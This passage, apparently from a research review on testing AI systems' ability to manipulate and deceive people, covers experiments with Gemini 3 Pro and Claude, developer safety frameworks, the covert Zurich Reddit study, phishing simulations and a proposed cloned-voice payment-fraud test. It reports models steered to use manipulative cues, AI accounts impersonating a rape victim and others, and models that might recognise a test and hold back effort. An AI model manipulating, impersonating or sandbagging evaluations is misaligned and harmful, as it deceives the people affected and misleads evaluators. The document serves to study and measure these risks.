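Talking with the model changed beliefs far more than it changed actions. In finance, the share of flipped beliefs was 27 to 30 percentage points higher with the model than with the cards, but the share of participants who staked their bonus was only 8 to 10 points higher. The second increase is hard to interpret because the published definition counts a stake in whatever strategy the participant chose. A conversation could therefore have raised the figure by making participants more confident, without moving them towards the fund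 that the model was promoting.

### More manipulation, similar results

Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues in the policy conversations but rarely changed the outcome. Only three of the twelve comparisons between the two kinds of steering, across all three subjects, were statistically significant. In those three, explicit steering strengthened more beliefs in finance and health, and flipped more beliefs in health.

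Some of the other nine comparisons do not rule out a real difference. In public policy, explicit steering flipped 49% of beliefs and non-explicit steering 46%, with a 95% interval for the gap from about −2 to +10 points. For donations, the interval is narrower, from about −3 to +3 points, so any difference is probably small. The most likely explanation is that one-sided argument produced most of the effect and appeals to guilt or fear added little.

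Health was different, perhaps because the model was so unconvincing there without the manipulative instructions. Participants in the health task rated its helpfulness at 2.7 on a five-point scale under non-explicit steering and 3.2 under explicit steering, compared with about 4 in the other two subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safeguards on medical topics made the model stick closely to its script. If so, the manipulative instructions may have helped partly by making its conversation livelier.

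The cue rates are approximate because another language model counted the cues. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include borderline cases. Such errors probably can't explain the gap between 8.8% of responses without explicit steering and 30.3% with it.

The researchers also found that participants changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned another group or cast doubt on institutions such as the news media. This doesn't establish that fear backfires, because a model may appeal to fear only after someone has started to resist. The researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

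### Differences between subjects and countries

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. They base this on odds ratios:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the share of people who showed the outcome after talking with the model, and q is the share who showed it after reading the cards. For strengthened beliefs under explicit steering, the ratio was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. But the table shows that the model strengthened beliefs in fewer finance participants (49%) than health participants (59%). Finance has the higher ratio because its cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs, compared with 58% for the health cards.

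The researchers acknowledge this problem. They presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group and the finance cards as analysts' opinions, and people may find reviews more convincing. Comparing a model with a control group is still right, since it removes changes that would have happened anyway. But the ranking of topics depends on how well somebody wrote the cards, so it is weak evidence that people are easier to manipulate about money than about health.

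The differences between countries have a similar weakness. Outcomes differed by country in all twelve tests (four outcomes in each of three subjects). Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to act on their views about policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened those views.

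These tests pooled everyone in a country, including the people who only read cards. If Indian participants sign more petitions whatever they read, the tests will show a difference between countries even when the model has the same effect in each. The policies also varied by country, and included farm subsidies in India and tax on private schools in the UK. Akbulut and colleagues are right that an evaluator shouldn't assume a British result holds in India, but they would need to compare the gap between model and cards across countries to find out whether the model's effect differs.

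### How the design probably affected success

Akbulut and colleagues varied the subject matter and country, but no other conditions in which participants interacted with the model. Any judgement about how those other conditions affected the results is therefore an inference from other experiments.

The ban on leaving the browser window probably made the model more successful, because it stopped people from checking the model's claims, as a real donor could by looking up the charity. The researchers needed the ban because they had invented the campaign groups, and a quick search would have revealed this.

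Inventing the organisations, funds and supplements probably also raised success, because nobody could have known anything about them beforehand, just as no nurse could have known the invented drug in Hofling's hospital experiment. But it may have lowered success in another way, because the model couldn't rely on the reputation of a real charity or bank.

Payment and the minimum of five rounds almost certainly raised success compared with ordinary use, because they ensured that people received the message. A test with compulsory conversation gives little evidence of how many people a manipulative chatbot would reach, though it may be a fair test of what happens to someone who has already decided to ask for advice.

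The small stakes probably led more people to commit money, because losing part of a £3 bonus hurts very little. They may also have made people less interested in the model's arguments, which would make careful arguments less effective and crude ones more effective.

Participants in the finance and health tasks thought they were testing a new AI platform, so nothing put them on guard against manipulation. This probably made manipulation succeed more often than it would in a study that warns its participants, but it also resembles real life. A more realistic test would have more reason to keep this feature than any other part of the design.

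Using text alone probably raised the model's success in policy arguments, because a model can fit many more claims into a chat window than into a phone call, but it probably lowered success in fraud, because an impostor can't imitate a familiar voice in text. Akbulut and colleagues note that they tested the model only as the manipulator, not as a tool for producing deceptive material for someone else to use. The study therefore doesn't cover a criminal who clones the finance director's voice and makes the call himself.

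The absence of a superior or a deadline probably also lowered success, at least for requests like the one the clerk receives. The one-sided cards probably did too, since a control group that read nothing would presumably have changed its views less. Some of these influences raise success and others lower it, and nobody has measured their sizes under this design, so the study sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what Gemini 3 Pro could do to people elsewhere.

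### Paying people to get the answer right

Most persuasion experiments give the target no reason to resist. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a reason by paying them for correct answers on a quiz. (Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study under Philipp Schoenegger's name.) The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, and the others chatted during the quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them.

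For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They were not allowed to search the web or consult another AI, and would be excluded if they did.

Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it, and 35.4% of the time when a person did. The 10.3-point gap is more informative than either figure, because the two groups answered the same kinds of question and differed only in who advised them. Neither figure is a rate of deception, since some people would have chosen the wrong answer without any advice.

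Because half the advice was true, this is one of the few persuasion experiments in which sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are meaningful. H is the share of true advice that people followed, and F is the share of false advice that they followed.

| Adviser | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
| Human, if only the criterion changed to Claude's | 90% | 44% | 1.42 | −0.55 |

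Claude's advantage came mainly from making people more willing to follow advice, true or false, which alone would account for about eight of the ten points. People were only slightly worse at telling true advice from false when it came from Claude, and much of that ability must have come from already knowing some of the answers. This fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that Claude succeeded by expressing more conviction than the human persuaders did.

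Payment for accuracy, the warning and the high share of false advice probably all lowered Claude's success, while the ban on searching probably raised it. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not. Quiz takers had ten chances to learn that their adviser was unreliable, whereas the clerk may have only one call in which to learn this.

Pooling experiments of this sort can't yet show how the target's situation affects the outcome. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined twelve results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but results varied widely between studies. It attributes much of that variation to the model, the conversation format and the subject, though twelve results are very few for separating three influences. All twelve came from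 online panels, and only one, from Liu and colleagues' quiz, measured behaviour. The analysis recorded who the participants were and how researchers recruited them, but not whether they were busy, had been warned or could check what they read.

### Which developers still test for manipulation

OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on the risk of AI persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, and model autonomy. The following year, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people and found that conversations with it shifted political opinions about 65% as much as conversations with humans did. In later tests, people rated a model's written arguments against replies from an online debating forum, or one model tried to talk another into making a payment. In April 2025,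 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked risks and left it to usage rules and monitoring.

The voice test was the most relevant of these to the clerk, because it measured changes of opinion in people who were listening instead of reading. A rating of how persuasive an argument seems is a poorer substitute, since it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Anthropic also tested written arguments on people in 2024, and Liu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that each generation of models is more persuasive than the last.

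Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision. Google first applied it to Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade, and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold or come near the lower "alert" level meant to give early warning.

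The comparison with the older model is weak evidence that nothing had changed. Even if 421 people talked with each model, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more. For flipped beliefs, a measure that applies to roughly half the participants, the difference would have to be about fourteen points. The report also gives no figure for the alert level, so an outsider can't tell how far below it the model scored, or whether a test with hurried participants would have brought the score closer to that level.

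Google's framework recommends a lower level of security for a model that reaches the threshold than for models that can automate AI research, partly because Google assumes that "social defenses" against large-scale manipulation are viable. The clerk's habit of ringing back is one such defence by a target. An experiment could measure whether people use these defences, but only if participants are free to check what they are told.

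The framework also has no lower threshold for manipulation that causes significant but not severe harm, although the April 2026 version added one for chemical and biological weapons and another for AI research and misalignment. A series of payment frauds, each ruinous for one company, could therefore fall short of any threshold.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fifteen pages to harmful manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes testing by independent outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, as one of three dual-use capabilities along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

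Other tests leave out the target. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions and counted how often they tried. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly any request. Google's outside testers had sent the same model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and reported few overtly harmful responses. The results may differ because Google's testers used different prompts or counted only the plainest cases as harmful. Both tests measured a model's propensity to produce harmful content, not whether that content would have persuaded anyone.

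### Public testing and the European code

The UK's AI Security Institute has probably tested AI systems with more people than any developer has reported. Gausen describes trials with nearly 100,000 participants. The largest was the study of 77,000 people that linked persuasion to the number of claims a model makes.

The institute's work on deception used games in which 16,000 people had a secret and an incentive not to reveal it if their partner was an AI. Gausen reports that AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of them. The participants had been warned and had a reason to resist, which should make people harder to deceive, so the result is more worrying than the same success with unsuspecting volunteers would be. But revealing a secret in a game has few consequences, and a player may enjoy the conversation more than winning.

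A third trial followed 3,500 people for a month and varied how much contact they had with an AI and how strongly it behaved like a companion. Over time, participants enjoyed the conversations less but sought them out more. The trial concerned attachment rather than deception, but it shows that evaluators can vary exposure over weeks, which matters if people trust a familiar chatbot more than a new one.

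Gausen says that most evaluations of influence don't involve people. The most common kinds test whether a model refuses a request or have it talk with a simulated user.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers who sign it to make their evaluations externally valid, meaning that the results reflect how the model behaves outside the test. For manipulation, the results must also reflect how people behave outside the test. The code's description of the risk mentions one condition of the target, which is being unaware of the influence or unable to reasonably detect it. But it leaves developers to decide how much work the target has, how long they have to do it and how much opportunity they have to check what the model tells them.

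Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code and the EU's AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. No ethical experiment can inflict harm on that scale, so a developer has to use small losses, such as a participant's lost bonus, as evidence about large ones, such as a victim's lost livelihood. That evidence is weaker the less the participant's situation resembles the victim's.

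### Which conditions the tests control

In the table, "set" means the researchers fixed a condition at one known value or rule, and "varied" means they compared at least two. "Not reported" means the named account of the test does not give this information.

| Test | Channel | Amount of contact | Workload | Warning | Chance to check | What the target can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Set | Set | Not reported | Set | Set (policy task) | Set |
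| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Set | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Set | Set | Not reported | Set | Set | Set |
| Gausen, deception games | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Set | Not reported | Set |
| Gausen, companionship trial | Not reported | Varied | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Of these tests, only the companionship trial varied any condition, and that was the amount of contact. In the only two tests that specified whether the target could check claims, the target could not.

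## Consent limits and simulated targets

The most realistic test of a finance director's cloned voice would be to phone real accounts clerks, not tell them it is research, and count how many pay. No ethics board should approve this, because the clerks would face fear and possible blame without having consented. Evaluators must therefore use either people who know something about the test or simulated targets.

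### What participants can agree to

Informed consent means that people learn what a study involves and what could happen to them, then freely agree to take part. Full disclosure can spoil a study of deception because people who expect misleading information may become suspicious and act differently, according to the misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, quoted in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Some researchers therefore tell participants that a study is about news consumption in general and reveal its real purpose afterwards, in a debriefing. Under authorised deception, participants agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them, without learning how.

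Debriefing can correct a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues ended their manipulation experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. But debriefing can't undo an hour that a participant spent believing they had ruined their employer, so researchers keep the stakes small.

| Condition | What it requires | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
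| Bad line, noise, second task, deadline | Ordinary informed consent | Very little |
| No warning about cloned voices | A cover story or authorised deception, then debriefing | People who don't know they are in a study |
| Money at risk | A bonus that the researchers supply | Loss of savings or a job |
| An angry superior | Authorised deception and a way to stop | Real fear of dismissal |

Velez and colleagues used something close to authorised deception in their eight-week field experiment. They disclosed in the consent form that participants might encounter persuasive information, but not that the chatbot would argue against their views on basic income. A long covert test is therefore possible with consent. The disclosure may have made participants more guarded, which the researchers list as a limitation.

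Researchers can also test part of a fraud without the theft. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an AI agent posed as a human on WhatsApp and tried to build emotional trust with volunteers, as romance scammers do before they ask for money. This can measure trust safely, but it doesn't measure whether a trusting person would then hand over their savings.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

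Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. Users post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Neither the users nor the volunteer moderators knew about the experiment, and the forum's rules already banned AI-generated comments.

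The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), justifies the design by citing the weaknesses of earlier studies, whose participants were paid and knew they were being observed. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had won deltas. For every post, the software drafted 16 replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament.

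The accounts argued under invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instruction given to the model for guessing users' characteristics, which falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent".

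Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, and replies based only on the post 16.8%. Replies from the model trained on comments that had earned deltas did so 9.0% of the time, and ordinary human comments 2.7%.

These rates come from 478 of the 1,061 posts the researchers commented on, because they left out posts that were later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI won roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human figure, so the deletions probably don't explain the whole lead.

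It's less clear what the lead measures. Ordinary commenters don't write 16 drafts, and honest ones can't make up experiences to support their argument. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an ethnicity. The results therefore reflect both skill in argument and impersonation, which makes them more relevant to deception than most persuasion research, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

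The draft also reports that users never voiced a suspicion that an AI was writing. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, however, reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts.

### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that suppressing the study was not justified because the risks were minimal and the insights important. On 26 April the moderators told their users. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

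The researchers first argued that the subject's importance justified breaking the forum's rules. They later apologised and decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also permanently stopped using the data.

The draft states that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to the university, however, the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, though this advice wasn't legally binding. The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had begun the experiment only after leaving in September 2024, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. The committee has since promised stricter reviews and consultation with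 online communities before experiments on them, but these would help little if researchers could still ignore its advice.

### Whether to use the results

Jaidka and Ahmed argue that researchers should be able to use the material, since persuasive AI systems already operate online and ignoring a documented episode doesn't make those systems safer. Their own study used only the AI's comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission, so it exposed no user to anything further.

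The Decoder reported that the moderators feared publication would encourage more experiments of the same kind. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research warns that companies cite ethical failures as a reason to restrict research in the public interest, while they continue to experiment on their own users. Its statement appears in the AI Incident Database's copy of *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025).

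The objections are stronger against the success rates than against the comments. Studying the comments reveals which tactics the AI used and does no new harm. The researchers have withdrawn the success rates, and outsiders can't recalculate them because the released comments don't indicate which treatment produced each one. The rates are still tempting to use because they come from people who didn't know they were in a study. But an evaluator who based a release threshold on them would be relying on figures that outsiders can't reproduce, and would give the next team a reason to skip consent.

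Experiments without consent vary in seriousness. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), bots gave awards to Reddit users, and some of the bots posed as human. The researchers did not ask for consent or debrief anyone, reasoning that users would hardly remember the award. An unexpected award from a supposed human is a much smaller deception than a false account of rape told to someone whose ethnicity and politics a model has inferred.

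### Simulated phishing at work

Many employers already deceive their staff in a limited way. In a simulated phishing campaign, a company sends its employees realistic fraudulent emails, records who clicks, and usually directs those who do to a training page. The emails arrive during ordinary work, so recipients are as busy and unsuspecting as they would be in a real attack, and the company keeps control of any information they give away.

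Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of one company. They concluded that people fell for the emails more from inattention than from ignorance. Training helped mainly as a reminder of the threat, since few people read the material. This complicates evaluation because every test makes staff more alert to the next, so the first email gives the best estimate of how unwarned employees behave.

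In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues asked 793 UK residents, all of whom used technology at work, to rate a planned campaign from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable). Each person read one of 16 versions. A campaign scored about 6.5 if it had no prior consent, promised no money and had no consequences for clicking.

| Change to the campaign | Effect on acceptance (points) |
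|---|---|
| Employees consent beforehand | +0.90 |
| The email promises a pay rise | −0.47 |
| Clicking leads to training | +0.29 (not significant) |
| Clicking leads to an interview | −1.64 |
| Clicking leads to dismissal | −3.37 |

Added up, these give an average score of about 7.4 for a campaign with consent and no penalty, and about 2.6 for one with no consent, a false pay rise and dismissal for clicking. But individual ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, so even a considerate campaign would probably offend some employees.

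The small effect of the pay rise may also understate how strongly people react when the promise is made to them. Tribune Publishing, a US newspaper company, tested its staff with emails promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 after years of layoffs and wage cuts. The staff were furious, and the dispute became public.

People can consent to a test without knowing when it will happen. The accounts clerk could agree in January to be tested at some point during the year and have forgotten about it by June. If the finance director let the company clone his voice, it could then use the clone to ring the clerk on a busy afternoon, and stop any payment before the money left. But in Schwab and colleagues' study, 64% of the 179 people who had been through a real campaign said that nobody had told them in advance. Asking first also creates problems, because people who refuse may differ from those who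 agree, and it isn't easy to refuse one's employer.

This compromise tests people under their real workload and takes them by surprise. But it can't use the full range of threats and promises available to an attacker, because the ones that would frighten or tempt people most are also likely to do the most damage to their trust in the company.

### Language models in the role of the target

An evaluator can avoid the consent problem by having a second language model play the clerk, so that no person is deceived. The evaluator can also run thousands of these conversations cheaply. However, the simulation would have to make the same mistakes as the real clerk to predict how often he would pay.

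The clerk misses a word because a colleague is talking, whereas a model receives the whole transcript, and telling it to be distracted mainly changes how it writes. The evaluator could delete words at random, but would need human data to know how many and which ones. The clerk also gets tired over his shift, while a model starts each conversation fresh unless someone writes tiredness into its instructions. Haste is no easier to imitate, because limiting the length of a model's reasoning doesn't reproduce the pressure of watching the clock while a caller waits. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to be wary of fraud, so a simulated clerk may obey too readily or object too often, in either case for reasons unrelated to fear of a boss.

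A model told that it is busy may reproduce the common belief that busy people are careless. In the workload experiment, doubling people's emails did not increase clicks on phishing links and may have reduced them. A simulation that followed the common belief would have shown more clicks, wrongly confirming what the researchers expected.

Researchers can tune a simulation to match human behaviour only if they already know the human results. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes work that scored simulated participants against eight classic experiments, including Milgram's on obedience, and tuned them towards a chosen level of bias. Nobody has measured how often a hurried clerk obeys a director's cloned voice on a bad phone line, so a simulation of that situation has no human result to match. Milgram's results may also be in a model's training data, which makes reproducing them a weak test.

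### How simulated and human responses compare

Simulations often get the direction of an effect right but not its size, according to the research reviewed in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026). The direction may be enough for choosing which conditions to study, but a release threshold depends on the size. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that models also differ from people in loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. This difference matters when the simulated decision is whether to send money.

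*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested persuaders first on a bot programmed to respond rationally and then on people playing the same role. Against the bot, human persuaders beat language models when the persuaders had to find out what the target knew and wanted. The second test used people because they might also respond to emotion or authority, which can work without any insight into the listener. The paper concludes that models can persuade without planning around what the listener knows and wants. A test that used only a perfectly rational target would miss persuasion through emotion or authority, and so understate what a model could do to a person.

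A simulated target can also seem human without behaving as a real target would. In *VicSim*, Li, Liu and Huang (2025) built simulated victims for training exercises. They trained a second model to spot synthetic text, which pushed the model playing the victim to imitate human grammar and emotion. Human raters found the result more humanlike than GPT-4. Such victims are useful for training, but they may not give in as often as real ones.

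*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) used language models to play both scammer and target. It acknowledges that its simulated targets can't capture people's emotional reactions, the susceptibility of vulnerable groups or what people do outside the conversation. A clerk's best defence against a scam may be an action outside the conversation, such as ringing the finance director on another phone.

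Akbulut and colleagues, who used human participants, point out that a test with simulated users is only as realistic as the simulation. That limit may apply to propensity as well as efficacy, because a model may change how often it uses manipulative tactics if simulated users resist more or less than people would. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a propensity score from simulated conversations holds for real ones.

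Tests that replay real users' messages can also mislead. Before their field experiment, Velez and colleagues replayed 100 opening messages that participants had written earlier, to see how often the chatbot would bring up basic income. It did so in 30% of conversations when told to argue for the policy and 23% when told to argue against it, but in only about 3.4% of conversations in the experiment itself. The replay was a poor guide to how often people would receive the message, though the conditions differed. Some of the earlier messages came from weeks in which participants had paid tasks, such as researching economic data, and the live system also removed some remarks that seemed forced.

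### What simulated targets are good for

Simulations work well for checking what a model will attempt. Velez and colleagues used them to test whether their two chatbots would argue the side assigned to them. One did so in 45 of 60 simulated exchanges and the other in 53 of 60. An evaluator can use the same method to find models that agree to run a scam, then spend the budget for human participants on those models. A refusal is weaker evidence than an agreement, because a determined attacker may find instructions that work.

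Pilot studies are another sound use of simulated participants. *UnexpectedParrots* uses their reasoning to find questions that different groups of people might interpret differently, before any person answers them. A mistake at this stage does little harm because the human study still follows.

Simulated targets can't yet be used to estimate acceptance rates or the effects of fatigue and deadlines on people. For that, a simulation would have to predict how human results change between conditions, in experiments that aren't described in its model's training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) catalogues how researchers have validated simulations, including by comparing average choices in economic games with human records. But a simulation can match an average without predicting how results change. Suppose that 40% of clerks would pay on a quiet day and 60% on a busy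 one. A simulated clerk who paid half the time on both days would have the right average but show no effect of being busy.

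## Setting the realism parameters

An evaluator who tests a cloned voice on people has to decide how good the phone line is, how busy the people are and whether they can call anyone back. Let θ (theta) stand for one complete set of these conditions, and S(θ) for the share of people the system deceives under them. Most laboratory tests measure S at a single θ.

A test could measure how often a voice-cloning system gets staff to approve an invented payment. The participants have worked in accounts and have agreed that the researchers may mislead them. In a training session, an actor playing the finance director introduces himself. The participants then spend 45 minutes approving invoices for a company that doesn't exist. The actor rings twice with genuine requests. Later an AI system rings with a clone of his voice, asks for a payment to a new account and answers whatever the participant asks.

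Most listening tests don't include a live conversation. Bhatti and colleagues played 10- to 15-second clips from the openings of scam calls, and they point out that real callers adapt to the target and increase the pressure.

| Step | In the cloned-voice test |
|---|---|
| Name the harm and the target | An approved payment to a false account; staff who can approve one alone |
| List the conditions | Line quality, workload, chance to ring back |
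| Find how often each occurs | Phone logs, invoice records, the director's diary, fraud reports |
| Choose levels | Clear line or poor mobile line; 10 or 25 invoices; director answers or doesn't |
| Keep a clean baseline | Clear line, 10 invoices, no ringing back |
| Check that each setting worked | Words understood, invoices left unfinished, people who knew the director's number |
| Report every setting | The success rate under all eight combinations |

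Evaluators need to settle the purpose of the test before they set the realism parameters, because the purpose determines which summary of S(θ) they will need. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union on automated tests without human participants, similarly advises evaluators to settle why they are testing before they choose any tasks.

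### From the harm to a list of conditions

The harm here is an approved payment, so the test counts approvals. Asking people whether the voice sounds real would be easier, but it would only measure how real it seems to them. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which tested whether an Amazon model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By one measure, expert-level instructions appeared in all four fields, but only one field showed a confirmed material improvement over what people could do with public tools.

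A voice-cloning system needs the same comparison with the tools criminals already have. If, on a bad phone line, an older free tool deceives 40% of clerks and a new system deceives 45%, the new system adds five percentage points.

The list of conditions should cover anything that might change the result and either varies between real calls or is under the attacker's control. There are soon too many combinations to test, since three conditions at two levels each make 8 and six make 64, so the evaluator has to hold some conditions constant. In this test, the director's rank, the urgency of his request and the absence of any warning about clones stay the same for everyone.

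Companies can easily find out how often the conditions occur in ordinary work. Phone systems can log the codec and lost packets for each call, accounting software shows how many invoices are waiting, and the director's diary shows when he can't answer. The conditions during actual frauds are harder to establish, because companies know only about the attempts that somebody noticed.

An evaluator can also write down a precise distribution that is wrong. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about conversations with language models. What people type depends on their own choices, the model's replies, the interface and their work, so specifying a distribution doesn't establish that future conversations will follow it. Similarly, last year's figures on phone fraud no longer apply if a company hears about cloned voices and its staff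 start ringing back more often.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar problem when it estimates how much of a pollutant people breathe or swallow. The EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) separate variability, the real differences between people and places, from uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. In the fraud test, the difference between good and bad lines is variability, while the evaluator not knowing how often fraudsters use bad lines is uncertainty. Recruiting more participants reduces neither. The EPA suggests asking experts for estimates where data are missing, and doing further work only on inputs that could change the decision.

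### Choosing levels and checking them

The two levels of each condition should be far enough apart to show an effect, but both should occur in real offices. If the line is so bad that nobody can make out the account number, the test measures nothing useful. People given the light workload should not be busy. The earlier experiment on phishing and workload compared busy people with very busy ones, which may be one reason it found no clear effect.

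An experiment can't measure the effect of a realistic condition if it imposes that condition on every participant. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of AI warnings against phone fraud, limited the time for each response in a simulated scam call to imitate real pressure. All the groups heard the same audio, and only the warnings differed. The experiment can therefore show whether warnings help people under time pressure, but not how much the time pressure harms them.

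In the baseline, participants cannot ring back, although real clerks often can. Participants therefore have only the conversation to go on, so the result depends more on the system. This restriction also matches most earlier studies. For the baseline, consistency across evaluations matters more than realism.

Each setting then needs a check that it had its intended effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which draws on medicine, psychology and other fields, also recommends this. For line quality, a separate group can write down what they hear. They should miss more words on the bad line but still get the amount and the account number. For workload, participants can rate how busy they felt, and the evaluator can count unfinished invoices. Without such a check, a null result is hard to interpret, because the setting may not have had its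 intended effect. In the voice experiment, for example, most listeners didn't find the digit task distracting.

The evaluator needs to check separately that participants had a real chance to ring back, because a number on page 30 of a staff handbook is easy to miss. The evaluator can ask afterwards who knew the number. Akbulut and colleagues took a similar precaution in their finance task by using a quiz to check that participants understood the investment before staking their bonus.

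Setting one parameter should also not change anything else. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message length and speed, its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 without the limits. People leaving early therefore doesn't explain why the limited AI was less persuasive.

The guidelines for randomised trials also recommend using attention checks, excluding people under rules set in advance, and analysing the results with and without them. In a fraud test, the main result should include everyone, because fraudsters reach inattentive people too.

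Researchers also need to check whether the AI caller recognises that it is being tested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, in its checklist for judging studies. A model that detects that the company doesn't exist might refuse to make the call or make it with less effort, and the study would then underestimate how easily people can be deceived.

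### Three summaries of the same results

The test results below are invented. The last column gives the evaluator's estimate of how often each combination occurs among ordinary calls about payments.

| Can ring back | Line | Workload | Approved the false payment | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Clear | Light | 20% | 6% |
| No | Clear | Heavy | 25% | 6% |
| No | Bad | Light | 30% | 2% |
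| No | Bad | Heavy | 45% | 6% |
| Yes | Clear | Light | 8% | 46% |
| Yes | Clear | Heavy | 15% | 18% |
| Yes | Bad | Light | 12% | 10% |
| Yes | Bad | Heavy | 30% | 6% |

An evaluator can reduce this table to one number in at least three ways. Writing θ₀ for the baseline conditions and w(θ) for the share of calls under conditions θ:

baseline: S(θ₀) = 20%

average: Σ w(θ) S(θ) ≈ 15%

95th percentile: the lowest rate that S(θ) doesn't exceed in at least 95% of calls = 45%

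The average is below the baseline because people can ring back on most calls, but the 95th percentile is more than twice the baseline. The EPA also describes pollutant exposure with several points on a distribution, including the mean, the 95th percentile and the maximum, rather than using one figure for every decision.

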